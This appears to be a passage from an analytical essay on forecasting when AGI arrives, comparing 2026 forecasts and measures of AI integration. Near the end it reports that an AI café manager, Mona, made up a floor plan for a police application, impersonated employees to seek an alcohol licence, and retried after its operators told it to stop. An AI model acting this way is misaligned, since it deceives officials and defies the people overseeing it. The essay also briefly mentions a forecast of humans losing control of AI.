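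The charter's word "most" makes this worse. AI will be doing most of the economy's work after 3.8 years if office work makes up 55% of the total, but only after 18.2 years if it makes up 45%. A small disagreement about how to count work can therefore change the forecast date of AGI by more than fourteen years, even if everyone agrees about the technology.

Price changes can also affect whether AI counts as doing most of the valuable work. Suppose office work accounts for 55% of spending, AI takes it over, and its price halves. If people buy the same amount as before, office work falls to 38% of spending. By this measure, AI would no longer be doing most of the valuable work, because the price of that work had fallen. A forecaster can avoid this problem by measuring work by the hours people spent on it in a fixed year, such as 2025.

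Employment can be a misleading measure of how much work machines do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan points out that machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly ten years ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, partly, he argues, because the potential demand for translation is almost unlimited. Machines could therefore do most of the world's translation without reducing the number of human translators. Forecasters who make separate predictions for each sector should specify whether they are predicting output, hours or jobs.

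### The forecasts of 2026

Dates in the news are often forecasts of what AI will be able to do, sometimes in only one field. In July, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gave forecasts for when AI could do all of AI research and development. In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) featured Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

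| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast | Date it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Ability, in one field |
| Wiblin | Full automation of AI research | Plausible in 2028, but possibly much later | Ability, in one field |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Ability |
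| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median of 2040 | Ability or integration |
| Narayanan | Fundamentally reorganised work | A couple of decades | Integration |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Growth in US output | 2.5% a year, around both 2030 and 2050 | Integration, indirectly |

**Kokotajlo** expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. In *AI 2027*, AI is integrated into the economy very soon after it becomes capable. His co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and robots start building more robots in 2028.

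The scenario relies on rivalry between countries as well as speed. Governments hand over control because they fear that a rival will do so first. In the formula, this rivalry makes s very large by removing most of the delay in getting consent. Rivalry may have this effect in armies and factories, but it is harder to see why fear of China would make a hospital in Ohio drop its prescribing rules.

The title has also led people to treat 2027 as a firmer forecast than it was. According to Lifland, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published. When the interviewer asked about superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland replied that "the answer changes depending on what milestone you're talking about".

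Patel announced in November that he had changed his mind over about three months. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, because a laboratory can test whether a new method works without a theory of why it works. His 2030 date is for AI's ability and excludes the time firms need to adapt. He has called slow diffusion an excuse for missing abilities, though, so he presumably expects firms to adapt quickly.

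Erdil doubts that AI can make ten years of progress in six months with a fixed supply of chips. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil specified that his forecast for a drop-in remote worker was for a system able to do "literally everything" that people do remotely, so it concerns ability. His median of 2040 for "full automation" is more ambiguous, because the term could mean that machines can do all work or that they are doing it. The second would be a much bolder forecast, since every licensing board and building site would have only fourteen years to adapt.

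Narayanan says that the last stage, adaptation, takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering. He makes an exception for a future break with the past, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. Kokotajlo forecasts that such a break will happen soon, so he and Narayanan disagree less about how ordinary technologies spread than about whether AI will remain one. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next fifty years. This is compatible with a transformed economy in twenty years, because "many jobs" can be far fewer than most jobs.

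The economists expected AI to improve a great deal but the economy to grow at close to its usual rate. On average, they put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, lists their reasons for expecting near-usual growth, including slow diffusion, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

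If AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist surveyed would expect growth of 3.5% a year around 2050. Even then, 55% of adults would still be working or looking for work, compared with about 62% now. AI experts expected faster growth in the same scenario, at 5.3% a year.

Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon such AI would exist. So even if the experts agreed on when it would exist, most of their disagreement about 2050 would remain.

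This is the best recent evidence on expert opinion, but the sample was small. Of the 4,866 experts invited, the final sample included 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, but could not adjust for everything that made people willing to spend about eight hours on a survey. The survey closed in February 2026, before the year's largest advances in mathematics.

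*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) groups people by when they expect AI to reliably do many work tasks. The "alarmed" expect this within five to ten years, and the "patient" expect it to take more than ten. The grouping is useful, but it combines AI's capability with its adoption, so someone who expects superhuman AI in 2028 but slow adoption would be hard to place.

### What to watch

Someone who holds the system view should forecast when AI will reach an ability and under what conditions, then forecast the effects separately. Even the first forecast requires careful reading of test results. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI fails at it half the time. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 the best models had reached tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours. But by METR's rule of thumb, models always succeed at about a third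 of the tasks at that limit, sometimes succeed at another third, and never succeed at the rest. Repeated attempts can complete the tasks at which models sometimes succeed, but an employer still needs people for the tasks that models never complete.

On the joint view, a new model should change a forecast less than a new law, an insurer's decision to cover AI errors, or a firm's decision to redesign its jobs around AI. Forecasters also watch AI companies' revenue, but it is easy to misread. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, and Wiblin calculates that if its recent growth continued, it would equal the whole world's output in early 2028, which nobody should expect.

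Revenue can also understate integration. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that AI cost about 3% as much as a person would have on the software tasks it completed. If that held for other work, $3 of AI revenue could represent $100 of human labour. Patel's comparison of AI sales with knowledge workers' wages would then greatly understate how much work AI was doing, although the 3% excludes the cost of people checking the results.

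Anyone who expects AI to do its own adapting needs evidence about s, and a café in Stockholm provides some. Andon Labs put an AI manager called Mona in charge of the café, and Wiblin describes the first two months. Mona managed two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It also made up the floor plan for that application and impersonated an employee to seek an alcohol licence. When its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

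The café sold about $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Mona could deal with officials, which suggests that s includes more than technical work. But officials who receive invented floor plans will take longer to check applications from AI, which would make s smaller. A profitable café with honest paperwork would be good evidence for fast integration, particularly if its owners had changed only the model.

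### Slow by definition

The joint view can make slow integration seem certain when it is not. If AGI means that AI already does most of the economy's work, then by definition no laboratory can create AGI on the day it finishes a model. This would be true whether integration took eighteen months or sixty years. The claim that integration will take decades is about A, s and k, and only evidence from firms, courts and hospitals can support it.

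Sudden changes could still happen before AGI in this sense arrives. A system could speed up AI research, help to run an army or break into banks while most of the economy carried on as before. Governments that waited for economic integration before responding would miss these changes.

A definition can also protect a forecast from being proved wrong. Suppose AI did 60% of office work by 2031. Someone who had predicted that AGI would take decades could say it was still far off because hospitals had not adapted yet. Patel tends to blame low sales on missing abilities, which is the opposite fault.

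The remedy is to say beforehand what would count as adaptation. Narayanan has made a start by speculating that, at a later stage, companies may stop buying software and write their own. Some organisations in the McKinsey survey had already built a tool instead of buying one, but that is still a long way from a reorganised industry. If most large companies were writing most of their own software by 2030, adaptation in that sector would have taken years rather than decades.
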